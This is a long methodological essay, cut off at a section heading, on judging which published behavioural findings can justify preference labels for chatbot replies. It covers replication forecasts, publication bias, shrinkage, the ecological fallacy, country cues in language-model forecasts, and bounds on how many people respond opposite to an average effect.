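Few developers will pay to replicate every study they use, so reliable forecasts of which studies will replicate would be valuable. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers, collected by two methods. In one, participants answered surveys and traded on prediction markets; in the other, small groups discussed each claim before giving their estimates. The markets were typically 73 percent accurate when checked against 37 high-powered replications, and the discussion groups were typically 68 percent accurate.

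Automated forecasts did worse at first. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems that could not tell claims that replicated from claims that did not. But SCORE began in 2019, and these systems came before today's language models, as Brian Nosek, one of SCORE's leaders, points out in an interview (Brown, 2026, *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust in Science*). The Center for Open Science then ran a competition for outside teams. In the first round, no team did better than giving every claim a 50 percent chance. In the third, 8 of 15 teams did (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*). Of the fifth of claims that the teams rated most likely to replicate, 61 percent did, compared with 29 percent of the fifth rated least likely.

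That round covered only 41 claims, all from research on health behavior. Even so, the gap is wide enough to help decide which studies to check first. It can't replace checking them, since about four in ten of the top-rated claims failed. Other shortcuts look weaker. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues found that measures of repeatability had a median correlation of only 0.08 with other possible signs of a credible paper.

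### What a correlation of 0.10 means for two people

Correlations are hard to picture. A more intuitive measure is the chance that a random person who received a treatment scores higher than a random person who did not. In an experiment with two groups of equal size, $r$ converts into Cohen's $d$, the difference between the group means in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

Now assume that the scores in each group follow a normal curve and are equally spread out. If one person comes from each group, the difference between their two scores also follows a normal curve. Its mean is $d$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ because the variances of the two scores add up. The chance that the treated person scores higher is therefore

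$$P(\text{treated} > \text{untreated}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $z$. For $r = 0.25$, $d$ is 0.52 and the chance is about 64 percent. For $r = 0.10$, $d$ is 0.20 and the chance is about 56 percent. With no effect at all it would be 50 percent, so the typical original study in SCORE was 14 points better than a coin toss, and the typical replication was 6 points better.

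These percentages give a sense of scale but don't describe any particular study. Many of the SCORE papers were not two-group experiments, and the correlations were partial correlations. Partial correlations leave out variation that other measured factors explain, so the raw scores of two groups may overlap more than the formula implies.

The invented study has the same effect size as the typical replication, a correlation of 0.10. In groups of 1,000, 60 percent of readers trusted the uncertain reply and 50 percent trusted the confident one. Because each reader either trusted the reply or did not, we can count pairs of readers directly instead of using the normal curve. If we pick one reader at random from each group, only the reader of the uncertain reply trusts what they read in 30 percent of pairs ($0.6 \times 0.5$), and only the reader of the confident reply does in 20 percent ($0.4 \times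 0.5$). In the other half, either both readers trust their replies or neither does. Counting half of these ties for the uncertain reply brings its share to 55 percent.

All of these figures compare two different people, so they do not give the share of people who would react better to the treatment than to the alternative. The formula would give 56 percent if the treatment raised everyone's score by a fifth of a standard deviation, but it could also give 56 percent if the treatment helped many people and harmed many others.

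### Advice that outlasted its evidence

Research on correcting false beliefs offers an example of a finding that people turned into advice on wording too early. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Nyhan and Reifler had 130 students read a mock news story from the 2004 US presidential campaign. The story quoted President Bush in a way that might suggest that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some students read a version that also described an official report that Iraq had no such stockpiles. This correction lowered agreement that Iraq had the weapons from 22 to 13 percent among non-conservatives, but raised it from 32 to 64 percent among conservatives. Nyhan and Reifler called the increase a backfire effect.

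There were only 33 conservatives, so a rough 95 percent interval for the 32-point rise runs from about zero to about 65 points. Nyhan and Reifler's own analysis, however, used all the students and found that the correction's effect clearly varied with ideology. The same paper, which introduced the backfire effect, also reports a modified version of the experiment run a few months later, in which the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggested several explanations for the reversal, including changes in the wording and in the Bush administration's case for the war.

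Cook and Lewandowsky (2011) drew practical lessons from this and other research in *The Debunking Handbook*, a short guide for people who correct myths. They warned that a correction could backfire in three ways. Repeating the myth could make it more familiar, using too many arguments could make the myth seem simpler and more attractive than the correction, and challenging someone's worldview could harden their belief. They cited Nyhan and Reifler for the third. They advised readers to avoid mentioning the myth if possible, use few arguments, and concentrate on the undecided.

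Larger studies then failed to find the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016; journal version 2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. In an earlier draft covering 36 issues, only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired (Poynter, 2016). Beliefs moved significantly toward the facts on 85 percent of issues among liberals and 83 percent among conservatives (Mind Hacks, *The backfire effect is elusive*, 2018). Ecker and colleagues (2020) tested the familiarity idea and found that people who first encountered a false claim in a correction did not end up with stronger misconceptions than people who had never encountered it.

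Lewandowsky, Cook and 20 colleagues (2020), including Reifler, Wood and Porter, changed the guide's advice in its next edition, *The Debunking Handbook 2020*. They wrote that backfire effects "are not as common as we used to think" and told readers not to hold back from debunking. They considered it safe in many circumstances to repeat a myth while refuting it. The only study that had directly tested the danger of too many arguments found that a larger number of relevant counterarguments generally works better.

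Someone building preference pairs from the 2011 handbook would have ranked a reply that never mentions the myth above one that names and refutes it, and a reply with three arguments above one with twelve. By 2020, the first set of labels would have lost most of its support and the second would probably have favored the worse reply, but neither problem would have been visible in the pairs themselves.

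Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, argues that later research and media coverage, more than the original study, exaggerated how general the backfire effect was. A developer who takes a rule from a handbook or a news story inherits that exaggeration, and should check the original study for its sample size and for results that went the other way.

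### What publication does to an average

Selective publication can inflate an effect even when every researcher is honest. Suppose a smaller version of the invented study has 200 readers for each reply, and the true effect is three percentage points. The standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves the result, is about five points, so only a difference of about ten points or more counts as significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published study that gets the direction right will overstate the effect at least threefold, and about 6 percent of published studies will get the direction wrong.

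Something similar has happened in research on nudges. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option, for instance by making one option the default or rewording a letter. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 400 effects from over 200 publications and found an average of $d = 0.43$. By the formula above, a random person who was nudged would score above a random person who was not about 62 percent of the time. Mertens and colleagues also saw signs of publication bias. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data and found an average of 0.04, with a 95 percent interval from 0.00 to 0.14, which lowers the 62 percent to about 51 percent.

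Such a correction depends on a statistical model of which studies went missing. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided that problem by using the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that run trials with government agencies. In 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 percent of the difference, and that differences in the kinds of nudge tested explain most of the rest.

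The complete records are the best guide here, and they show that the average effect was real and in the expected direction, but about a sixth of the size reported in journals. The near-zero average from Maier and colleagues is less informative about any one nudge, because the studies varied widely and some nudges may work well. A developer who wants to label default options or reworded letters needs an estimate for that kind of change.

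Averaging over mixed studies has also led to a dispute about correcting science misinformation. A preregistered meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín combined 245 effects from 75 studies on correcting false beliefs about science. The average was $d = 0.11$, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.26, and they concluded that such corrections had on average been unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, disputed that conclusion. They disagreed over whether the meta-analysis should have combined different kinds of effect. In a published *Reply* (2026), the meta-analysts defended the practice as "the essence of meta-analysis". For a developer, the useful comparison is between people who saw a correction and people who saw the same false claim without one, because a chatbot can either correct the claim or leave it uncorrected. An average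 that mixes this comparison with others can't determine the label, even if it is calculated carefully.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, goes further, arguing that readers should never take such averages at face value, partly because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. That is a good reason to look at the individual studies, but it doesn't justify relying on whichever one a developer happens to know.

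### Choosing and shrinking an estimate

A developer should start with the evidence that selection could have distorted least. A large preregistered experiment at several sites is a good choice because the researchers committed to one analysis in advance and the result doesn't depend on one laboratory or group of students. A complete set of trials, such as the nudge units' records, is also good. A meta-analysis also qualifies if its studies test the comparison the label depends on and its average survives a correction for publication bias.

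Most findings about how to word a reply will have nothing so strong behind them, and the developer should shrink those estimates toward zero. If $\hat{e}$ is the published effect, $s$ its standard error, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true effects of similar changes, a standard formula is

$$\text{shrunken effect} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\;\hat{e}$$

The formula assumes that true effects follow a normal curve centered on zero, so it shrinks estimates toward zero, and it shrinks noisy estimates more than precise ones. Suppose the true effects of small wording changes on trust have a standard deviation of three percentage points. The invented study has a standard error of 2.2 points, so its ten-point effect shrinks to about 6.5, and the chance that the true effect has the opposite sign is below one in a thousand. If the study had found the same ten-point effect with only 400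 readers, the result would still narrowly pass the significance test. But the standard error would be about five points, the effect would shrink to 2.7, and the chance of the opposite sign would be about 15 percent.

The choice of $\tau$ matters, and the developer should take it from large trials of similar changes if there are any. If there are none, the developer can use a crude discount based on SCORE. The median correlation in the replications was 40 percent of the original median, and applying that ratio would reduce an effect of ten points to about four. Neither method fully corrects for researchers who tried many analyses and reported the best one, and a developer who suspects that should discount the result further or ignore it.

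The developer should then set aside any finding whose direction remains in doubt. The acceptable level of doubt depends on how much harm a reversed label could do, but a 15 percent chance of training the model in the wrong direction on 10,000 pairs seems hard to justify when a larger experiment could reduce it. If the direction is clear but the effect is small, the developer can keep the finding and perhaps express its strength in a soft label.

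A developer building preference pairs usually loses less by setting aside a doubtful study than a policymaker does. In the interview with Brown, Nosek warns that people who reject all imperfect evidence are left with ideology and intuition, and he recommends using the best evidence available while being open about its uncertainty. But he is discussing government policy, where a decision often can't wait. The developer can usually ask people to compare the two actual responses instead. For the studies that remain, the developer should record which labels depend on which study, so that they can find and remove those labels if a later replication fails.

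## Why a group average can mislead about its members

Suppose that larger studies confirm the ten-point effect on trust. The developer then has a solid fact about groups of readers, but each of the 10,000 labels concerns a reply to one person. Moving from the one to the other risks the ecological fallacy. ("Ecological" here has nothing to do with nature. Sociologists used the word for research on areas and the people who live in them.) Writers often run three different mistakes together under this name:

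1. reading a correlation between groups as a correlation between individuals
2. reading differences between people as changes within one person
3. reading a positive average effect as a sign that most people gain

### Foreign birth and illiteracy in the 1930 census

The classic example is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which compared two ways of calculating a correlation from the same US census. Sociologists at the time often had percentages for areas but no records of individuals, so they correlated the percentages and drew conclusions about people, usually without mentioning that they had substituted area data for individual data.

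The census covered about 97 million people aged ten and over. Among those born abroad, 9.9 percent were illiterate, compared with 3.1 percent of those born in the United States. Across individuals, foreign birth and illiteracy had a small positive correlation of 0.118. Robinson then treated each state as a single data point and found a correlation of −0.526 between its percentage of foreign-born residents and its percentage of illiterate residents. When he used nine large regions instead of states, the correlation was −0.619. In 2011, Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found errors in some of the state figures and corrected the state correlation from −0.53 to −0.46, which is still negative.

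The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where native-born people were more literate than elsewhere. States with many immigrants therefore had low illiteracy overall, even though immigrants were more often illiterate than their neighbors.

The percentages of a state's residents who are foreign-born and who are illiterate don't show how many people are both. If 10 percent are foreign-born and 5 percent are illiterate, every illiterate resident might be an immigrant, or none might be. Even when a group correlation has the same sign as the individual correlation, it can be much larger. For race and illiteracy, Robinson found a correlation of 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across regions.

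Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, reproduce the reversal with two imaginary polling stations.

| | Station 1 | Station 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men as a share of eligible voters | 20% | 60% |
| Turnout among men | 75% | 50% |
| Turnout among women | 69% | 25% |
| Overall turnout | 70% | 40% |

Men vote at a higher rate than women at both stations, but turnout among both groups is lower at the second station, which has more men. An analyst who has only the top and bottom rows therefore sees turnout fall as the share of men rises. By extending that trend to an all-male station and an all-female one, the analyst would wrongly estimate turnout at 10 percent for men and 85 percent for women.

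The psychologist E. L. Thorndike wrote about this problem in 1939, and Selvin named it the "ecological fallacy" in 1958, according to an article by Hubert and Wainer that Gelman (2011) quotes in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*.

### When group figures are a safe guide

Robinson concluded that researchers could not validly use group correlations in place of individual ones. Later work is less absolute. Firebaugh (1978), in *A Rule for Inferring Individual-Level Relationships from Aggregate Data*, gave a condition under which the inference is safe. Let $X_{ig}$ be a characteristic of person $i$ in group $g$, such as foreign birth, let $\bar{X}_g$ be the group's average of that characteristic, and let $Y_{ig}$ be the outcome:

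$$Y_{ig} = a + b\,X_{ig} + c\,\bar{X}_g + e_{ig}$$

Here $b$ is the relationship between individuals in the same group, $c$ is the difference associated with living in a group that has more such people, and $e_{ig}$ is everything else. Averaging over each group gives

$$\bar{Y}_g = a + (b + c)\,\bar{X}_g + \bar{e}_g$$

A researcher with only group averages therefore estimates $b + c$ instead of $b$. The two are equal when $c$ is zero, meaning that the makeup of a group makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same characteristic. In the census, $b$ was positive, but $c$ was negative and larger in magnitude, because native-born people were more literate in places with many immigrants.

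Group data alone can't show whether the condition holds. Gnaldi and colleagues explain that the leftover errors from a regression on group figures are always uncorrelated with the groups' makeup, whether or not the estimate is biased. They tested three standard methods against individual voting records from a 2012 primary election in Palermo, and all three gave substantially wrong estimates.

Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, give an example from the 1968 US presidential election. The segregationist George Wallace did worse in South Carolina counties with more Black residents, but better in such counties in neighboring North Carolina. In a survey, only 0.3 percent of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for Wallace, so it would be wrong to infer from the county results that Black North Carolinians supported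 him. White voters in North Carolina had supported him most strongly where more Black people lived.

Some methods adjust for such differences between places, but when Kuriwaki and McCartan tested them on data with known answers, all of them tended to overestimate how much voting divided along racial lines. A similar error in cultural labels built from group data would exaggerate how different two cultures are, though the tests used American elections, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even a correct estimate gives only the average for a category of people, such as Black voters, and doesn't show how much they differ from each other.

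### Differences between people and changes within one person

People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice. But if one typist speeds up, they make more mistakes. In *Individuals are not small groups, II*, Kurz (2019) discusses this example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. Both correlations are about individuals, so collecting data on people instead of states doesn't solve the problem. Kurz, a clinical psychologist, points out that much of the evidence linking anxiety and depression comes from measuring many people once. Such data can show that anxious people are often depressed, but not that the two rise and fall together in every person.

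*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) compares variation across people with variation across one person's measurements. It uses six samples of 87 to 94 people, with as many measurements of each person as there were people in the sample, which makes the two kinds of variation comparable. The group and individual averages agreed to some degree, but the variance around them was two to four times as large within individuals as within groups. A group result can therefore be roughly right about the average person and still give far too much confidence about any particular person.

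They attributed the gap to a lack of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the statistics of many people at one time match those of one person over a long time. This requires that everyone follow the same process and that the process not change over time. Human moods and habits seldom meet these conditions.

In a reply titled *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried (2019) objected that some group results can apply to individuals even without ergodicity. For example, people may differ in their usual level of anxiety, which is enough to rule out ergodicity. If a night of bad sleep still raises everyone's anxiety by the same amount, a group estimate of that effect applies to each of them.

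The reply's logic is correct, but it doesn't shrink the differences that Fisher and colleagues measured. By that logic, the developer needs to check only whether readers react in the same direction to an admission of uncertainty, even if they differ in how much they trust chatbots generally. Checking this requires repeated measurements of the same readers, which the invented study doesn't have.

### A positive mean when most people lose

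Suppose a change in wording raises satisfaction by 10 points for 30 percent of users and lowers it by 2 points for the other 70 percent. These numbers are invented too. The average effect is

$$0.30 \times 10 + 0.70 \times (-2) = 3.0 - 1.4 = +1.6$$

A large experiment would correctly show that the new wording raises mean satisfaction by 1.6 points, the same difference it would show if every user gained 1.6 points. But users' responses differ here, so if a developer labeled the new wording as the preferred one for each of 10,000 users, about 7,000 of the labels would be wrong. Giving all of these users the new wording would still raise total satisfaction by 16,000 points, so the same labels could be defensible as a single choice for everyone.

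An average effect can also be negative when most people benefit. If a wording makes 90 percent of users gain 1 point and the other 10 percent lose 20, its average effect is −1.1 points. A majority vote would favor this wording, but judging it by its average effect would lead us to reject it.

Replacing the mean with the median doesn't fix the problem. Suppose three users have satisfaction scores of 10, 20 and 30 under the old wording, and 25, 18 and 28 under the new wording. The median rises from 20 to 25, even though two of the three users are worse off. An experiment that shows each person only one version can estimate the median score for each wording, but not the median individual effect, because that depends on how each person's score differs between the two versions.

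In the study of 2,000 readers, the average effect of 0.10 means that the share of readers who would trust only the uncertain reply is ten percentage points larger than the share who would trust only the confident one. About half of the readers would trust the confident reply, so no more than half can trust only the uncertain one. The results therefore contradict the claim that "most readers trust the answer only when it admits uncertainty." They also limit how many readers the uncertain wording could have put off.

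### Survey averages and experimental averages

A randomized average effect differs from an ecological correlation in how the groups are formed. In the census example, people were grouped by where they chose or happened to live, and the same history affected their literacy. In the invented study, chance alone decided which reply each reader saw. Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that safe inference from group data requires a group's makeup to be unrelated to how its members behave, just as an experiment requires treatment to be unrelated to how people would react. Random assignment ensures this in an experiment, but group data have no comparable safeguard.

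So citing the 1930 census is the wrong objection to the invented study, because the study's average effect is the mean of the readers' individual effects, and its sign can't result from how readers sorted themselves into groups.

The objection does apply to labels based on surveys, such as those in *CultureLLM*. Suppose more religious countries score higher on some measure of caution, and a developer infers that a user from one of those countries will want more cautious advice. The developer is repeating the census mistake, because the correlation might be absent or reversed among people within each country.

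A developer who bases labels on experiments may also mistake the positive mean for evidence that most users gain, or mistake a comparison between people, such as the 55 percent figure for random pairs of readers, for a forecast about one person. The invented study also recorded only one reaction per reader, whereas a chatbot user may read hundreds of replies. An admission of uncertainty could raise trust the first time and irritate the user by the fiftieth. Only an experiment that follows the same people over many replies could detect that change.

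### National scores and individual people

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, used surveys of IBM employees to score countries on dimensions such as individualism. In *Culture's Consequences* (1980, revised 2001), he warned readers not to apply these scores to individual people, and wrote that cultures are not "king-size individuals". One reason is that survey answers can correlate between countries but not between individuals, as happened with the questions he used to score power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power.

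*Mind the level*, a critique of two psychology papers, notes that one of them reported a correlation of −0.50 between religiosity and life satisfaction across nations, whereas meta-analyses of individuals show a positive relationship. A developer who relied on the national figure to decide how a chatbot should discuss faith with an unhappy user would wrongly assume that more religious people tend to be less satisfied with their lives.

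Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested whether language models capture differences between individuals as well as differences between countries. Silicon sampling means having a model answer a survey in place of a person whose characteristics appear in the prompt. Wang took 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey and turned 20 facts about each, such as age, education and political leaning, into a short description. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, then answered 42 survey questions as each respondent, or predicted how that respondent would answer. Wang correlated the simulated answers with the actual ones, first using country averages and then using the answers of individuals within the same country.

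Qwen matched real country averages moderately well when the prompt named the country. The median correlation with those averages was −0.03 when the prompt gave only gender, age and birth year, and 0.52 when it also gave the country's name. The name worked just as well without any personal details. With the full description, the correlation was 0.44.

Both models failed to predict individuals. The median correlation within countries was at most 0.028 for both models and both styles of prompt. The descriptions did contain useful information, since an ordinary regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210. Wang ran the same prompts twice and found that 95 percent of the variation the model produced among people in the same country was random.

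In another test, the prompt named the wrong country for each respondent. On questions whose answer scale ran in the expected direction, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries fell to 0.34, compared with 0.40 when the prompt named no country and 0.56 when it named the right one, so the model was evidently using the name. Wang calls this a country-level assumption, meaning that the model attaches a single expectation to the country's name and details about the person do little to change it. The study can't show whether that expectation comes from survey results in the training data or from stereotypes.

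The prompt format caused part of the failure. On 11 of the 42 questions, the model ranked the countries backwards, most severely on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. The prompts mostly gave the answer scale as numbers without labels, and the model apparently misread which end meant agreement. Labeling the ends of the scale in words removed most of the problem in a test on 22 questions. It also raised the median correlation within countries from 0.010 to 0.079, still well below the regression's.

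These results matter for how developers check culturally trained models. Xu, Leng and colleagues, for instance, scored models by how closely they matched each country's majority answers. A model can do well on such a score and still predict almost nothing about individuals in that country. In Wang's data, the model did not predict individuals best in the countries whose average answers it matched best. It matched Switzerland's averages better than Israel's, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.75 across the 42 questions, but its correlation with individual answers was lower for the Swiss (0.014) than for Israelis (0.077).

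The country averages were not especially useful either. Averaging the real survey results of a country's neighbors, without a language model, gave a typical error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for Qwen.

Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, and all the prompts were in English. Larger models may infer more from a demographic description. But Wang also cites work by Park and colleagues in which the improvement came from richer information about each person. Models given people's own interviews or survey answers reproduced their responses 82 to 86 percent as consistently as the people reproduced their own responses two weeks later.

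### What a person's country adds to a forecast

Group averages can still help in judging individuals. If a developer knows only that a user lives in Jordan, Jordanian survey results are a better starting point than results from the whole world. Insurers and doctors routinely reason from group rates. But it is a mistake to treat a group rate as a fact about the person, or to keep using it once better information is available.

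Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or Spurious Cue*, measured both the benefit and the risk with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.6-Flash. Five models saw ten survey answers from one anonymous person and forecast that person's answers to seven other questions. The main test used 72 people, 12 each from China, France, Great Britain, Italy, Jordan and the United States. For each person, the models made forecasts under four conditions:

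- with no country in the prompt
- with the true country
- with a randomly chosen country whose origin the prompt did not explain
- with the same random country and a statement that chance had picked it, independently of the person's record

Using the true country lowered the Brier loss by 0.040 (95 percent interval, 0.024 to 0.056). Brier loss is a penalty for inaccurate probabilities and runs here from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, the improvement is about the same as raising the probability of the correct answer from 60 to 63 percent. The gain is small even though Lyu and colleagues had chosen the seven questions because country helped predict the answers. Much of it came from one question about unwanted neighbors, without which the average gain was 0.022.

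Naming a random country also moved the models' forecasts toward that country's typical answers, on average by 21.4% of the gap between that country and the average of all six. Telling the models that the country was random made no detectable difference, with a shift of 21.4% either way. All five models shifted, from 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to about 40% for Gemini-3.6-Flash when the prompt didn't explain how the country was chosen.

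Following a random label lowered accuracy only slightly on average, by 0.014 without the statement and 0.011 with it, and neither loss was clearly different from zero. The losses were about as small in a second set of 504 people, but there they were statistically clear. Only two of the seven questions covered everyone in that second set. One model, Qwen3.7-Max, did clearly worse with random labels even in the first, smaller set.

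Lyu and colleagues tested only one way of disclosing that the label was random, so a stronger warning might work better. Until someone finds one that does, a developer who puts a user's country in the prompt should make sure it is correct, rather than guess it from a name or language and rely on a disclaimer to limit the effect.

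## How many people respond the other way

Nobody can find out whether a reader in the invented study who trusted the uncertain reply would also have trusted the confident one, because that reader saw only one reply. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In one of Holland's examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic program and takes a test at the end. Nobody can observe the score the same child would have received that year under the standard program.

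Researchers can still estimate the average effect, but Holland warns that when effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to the one person of interest, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". To find out how often a label is wrong about its reader, a developer therefore needs to know how many readers react the other way. The experiment can't determine that number exactly, but it does rule out some values.

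### The range that the experiment allows

Each reader would trust only the uncertain reply, only the confident reply, both, or neither. Call the first three shares $G$ (readers who gain from the uncertain wording), $L$ (readers who lose from it) and $B$ (readers who trust both). The study shows that

$$G + B = 0.60, \qquad L + B = 0.50, \qquad \text{so} \quad G - L = 0.10$$

Everyone in $L$ trusts the confident reply, so $L$ can't exceed 50 percent. Everyone in $L$ also distrusts the uncertain reply, and only 40 percent of readers do that, so the real ceiling is 40 percent. The floor is zero. Since $G$ is always ten points larger than $L$, between 10 and 50 percent of readers gain. These are the two extreme populations:

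| Readers who would trust | Fewest losers | Most losers |
|---|---|---|
| only the uncertain reply | 10% | 50% |
| only the confident reply | 0% | 40% |
| both | 50% | 10% |
| neither | 40% | 0% |

Both populations would produce the results of the invented study. A larger experiment would measure the 60 and 50 percent more precisely, but it would not show how much the two groups of trusting readers overlap. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that no method can narrow the range further without more information about the readers. The range shrinks to a single number only in special cases, for instance if everyone had trusted one of the replies.

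Suppose that 10,000 users resemble these readers, and that each label makes a claim about one of them. If as few users as possible respond the other way, the labels are right for 1,000 users and wrong for none, and the wording makes no difference to the other 9,000. If as many as possible do, the labels are right for 5,000 and wrong for 4,000. The labels could therefore be right for anywhere from 56 to 100 percent of the users to whom the wording matters.

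If readers' reactions to the two replies were independent, 30 percent would gain and 20 percent would lose. The true share who lose is probably lower, because people who trust chatbots in general will tend to trust both replies and skeptics will tend to trust neither, but this is a guess that the experiment didn't test.

### Yes-or-no answers and ratings

For a yes-or-no outcome, $G - L$ equals the average effect, so a positive average always means that more people gain than lose. This isn't always true for ratings on a scale, because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses, as in the earlier satisfaction example. Converting the ratings into "trusts" and "doesn't trust" makes it true again, but only among readers who cross the chosen line, and readers whose ratings change without crossing it are counted as unchanged.

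An advantage of ratings is that their full distribution can reveal people who lose even when the average improves. Suppose readers rate their trust from 0 to 10, and 40 percent of those who see the uncertain reply give a score below 5, while only 25 percent of those who see the confident reply give 5 or less. At least 15 percent of readers would then score the confident reply above 5 and the uncertain one below 5, even if the average favors the uncertain reply because other readers give it a 10. Kallus's general rule is to try every cutoff and take the largest gap between the two percentages as the minimum share of people who lose. A developer who has only the two means can't do this, so it is worth asking the researchers for the full distribution.

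### What facts about the readers add

Researchers can narrow the range with covariates, which are facts about people recorded before the experiment. Suppose half the readers in the invented study know the subject of the question well and half don't, and that their answers divide as follows:

| Readers | Trust the uncertain reply | Trust the confident reply | Share who lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the subject | 90% | 60% | 0% to 10% |
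| Don't know it | 30% | 40% | 10% to 40% |
| All readers | 60% | 50% | 5% to 25% |

The overall results haven't changed, but now at least 5 percent of readers must lose, because the average effect is negative among people who don't know the subject. The ceiling drops from 40 to 25 percent. In Kallus's general formula, $p_u(X)$ and $p_c(X)$ are the shares of readers with characteristics $X$ who trust the uncertain and the confident reply, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all readers:

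$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{p_c(X) - p_u(X),\ 0\}\big] \;\le\; L \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{p_c(X),\ 1 - p_u(X)\}\big]$$

A covariate can help even when the average effect is the same in every group. Suppose the researchers had instead started the study by asking participants how much they trust chatbots in general. If 95 percent of the more trusting half trusted the uncertain reply and 85 percent the confident one, compared with 25 and 15 percent of the other half, the average effect would be ten percentage points in both halves. But at most 5 percent of the first half and 15 percent of the second could have trusted only the confident reply. The question would therefore have lowered the overall ceiling from 40 percent to 10 percent.

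Real covariates are often less informative. Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, counseling from a public agency, or counseling from a private firm, and recorded who found work within six months. Moving everyone from private to public counseling would have raised employment slightly on average. The data were consistent with this move harming nobody until covariates were included, which put the minimum share of people harmed above zero even after allowing for sampling error. So the move would have left some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work, although nobody could identify them.

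The same limit applies to labels that depend on the reader's group. Based on the table above, a developer could prefer the uncertain reply for readers who know the subject and the confident reply for the rest. These labels could still be wrong for up to 20 percent of all readers, because people within each group may differ.

### Why subgroup differences need so many readers

Holland suggests a partial check on whether an effect is the same for everyone, which is to divide the population into subgroups and estimate the average effect in each. If the averages differ, the effect can't be constant. Matching averages are only weak evidence that it is constant, because men and women could both gain ten points on average while 40 percent of each group lost points.

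The check also takes far more data than estimating the average effect does. In the invented study, the standard error of the ten-point effect is 2.2 points. If the readers are split into two equal subgroups, each subgroup's effect has a standard error of 3.1 points because each has half as many people. The difference between the two effects combines both errors, so its standard error is 4.4 points, twice that of the overall effect. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many readers.

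That calculation assumes that the difference between subgroups is as large as the average effect. If it is half as large, five points instead of ten, the researchers need 16 times as many readers, or 32,000, to detect it as reliably as they detected the overall effect. With 2,000, they would have about a one-in-five chance of a significant result. If a subgroup is only a tenth of the readers, its estimated effect would have a standard error of seven points, so the subgroup could react in the opposite direction without the study showing it clearly.

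Most experiments can't meet these requirements, so finding no significant differences between groups is usually weak evidence that everyone reacts alike. Significant differences also need caution, because researchers who test 20 irrelevant characteristics should expect about one to pass the usual threshold by chance. A striking subgroup result can spread widely before larger studies fail to find it, as happened with the backfire effect that Nyhan and Reifler found among 33 conservatives.

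### Measuring the same person many times

We can sometimes observe both reactions in the same unit. Holland's example is a light switch, which most people would test by flicking it on and off. This assumes that the response doesn't depend on when the test happens and that the first test doesn't affect the second. The second assumption fails when a reader sees the same answer in two different wordings, because they already know the answer when they read the second one.

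Researchers can partly avoid this by showing a reader many different questions and choosing the wording of each reply at random. This gives the average effect of the wording on that reader across questions, but not its effect on any single reply. The estimate is also imprecise. With 50 uncertain and 50 confident replies, and trust at 60 and 50 percent, one reader's estimated effect has a standard error of about ten points. If every reader's true effect were +10 points, about one reader in six would show a negative difference by chance, and a researcher who counted those readers would wrongly conclude that a minority respond the other way.

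A multilevel model is meant to prevent this mistake. It estimates the average effect and the true spread between people together, after allowing for the noise in each person's data. If individual effects follow a normal curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the share of people whose effect has the opposite sign to a positive average is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

If the average effect is ten points, a standard deviation of five implies that about 2 percent of people respond the other way, and a standard deviation of 20 implies about 31 percent. The spread relative to the average is what matters for a hard label, so even a small spread can mean that many people respond the other way when the average effect is also small.

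### Seeing both replies at once

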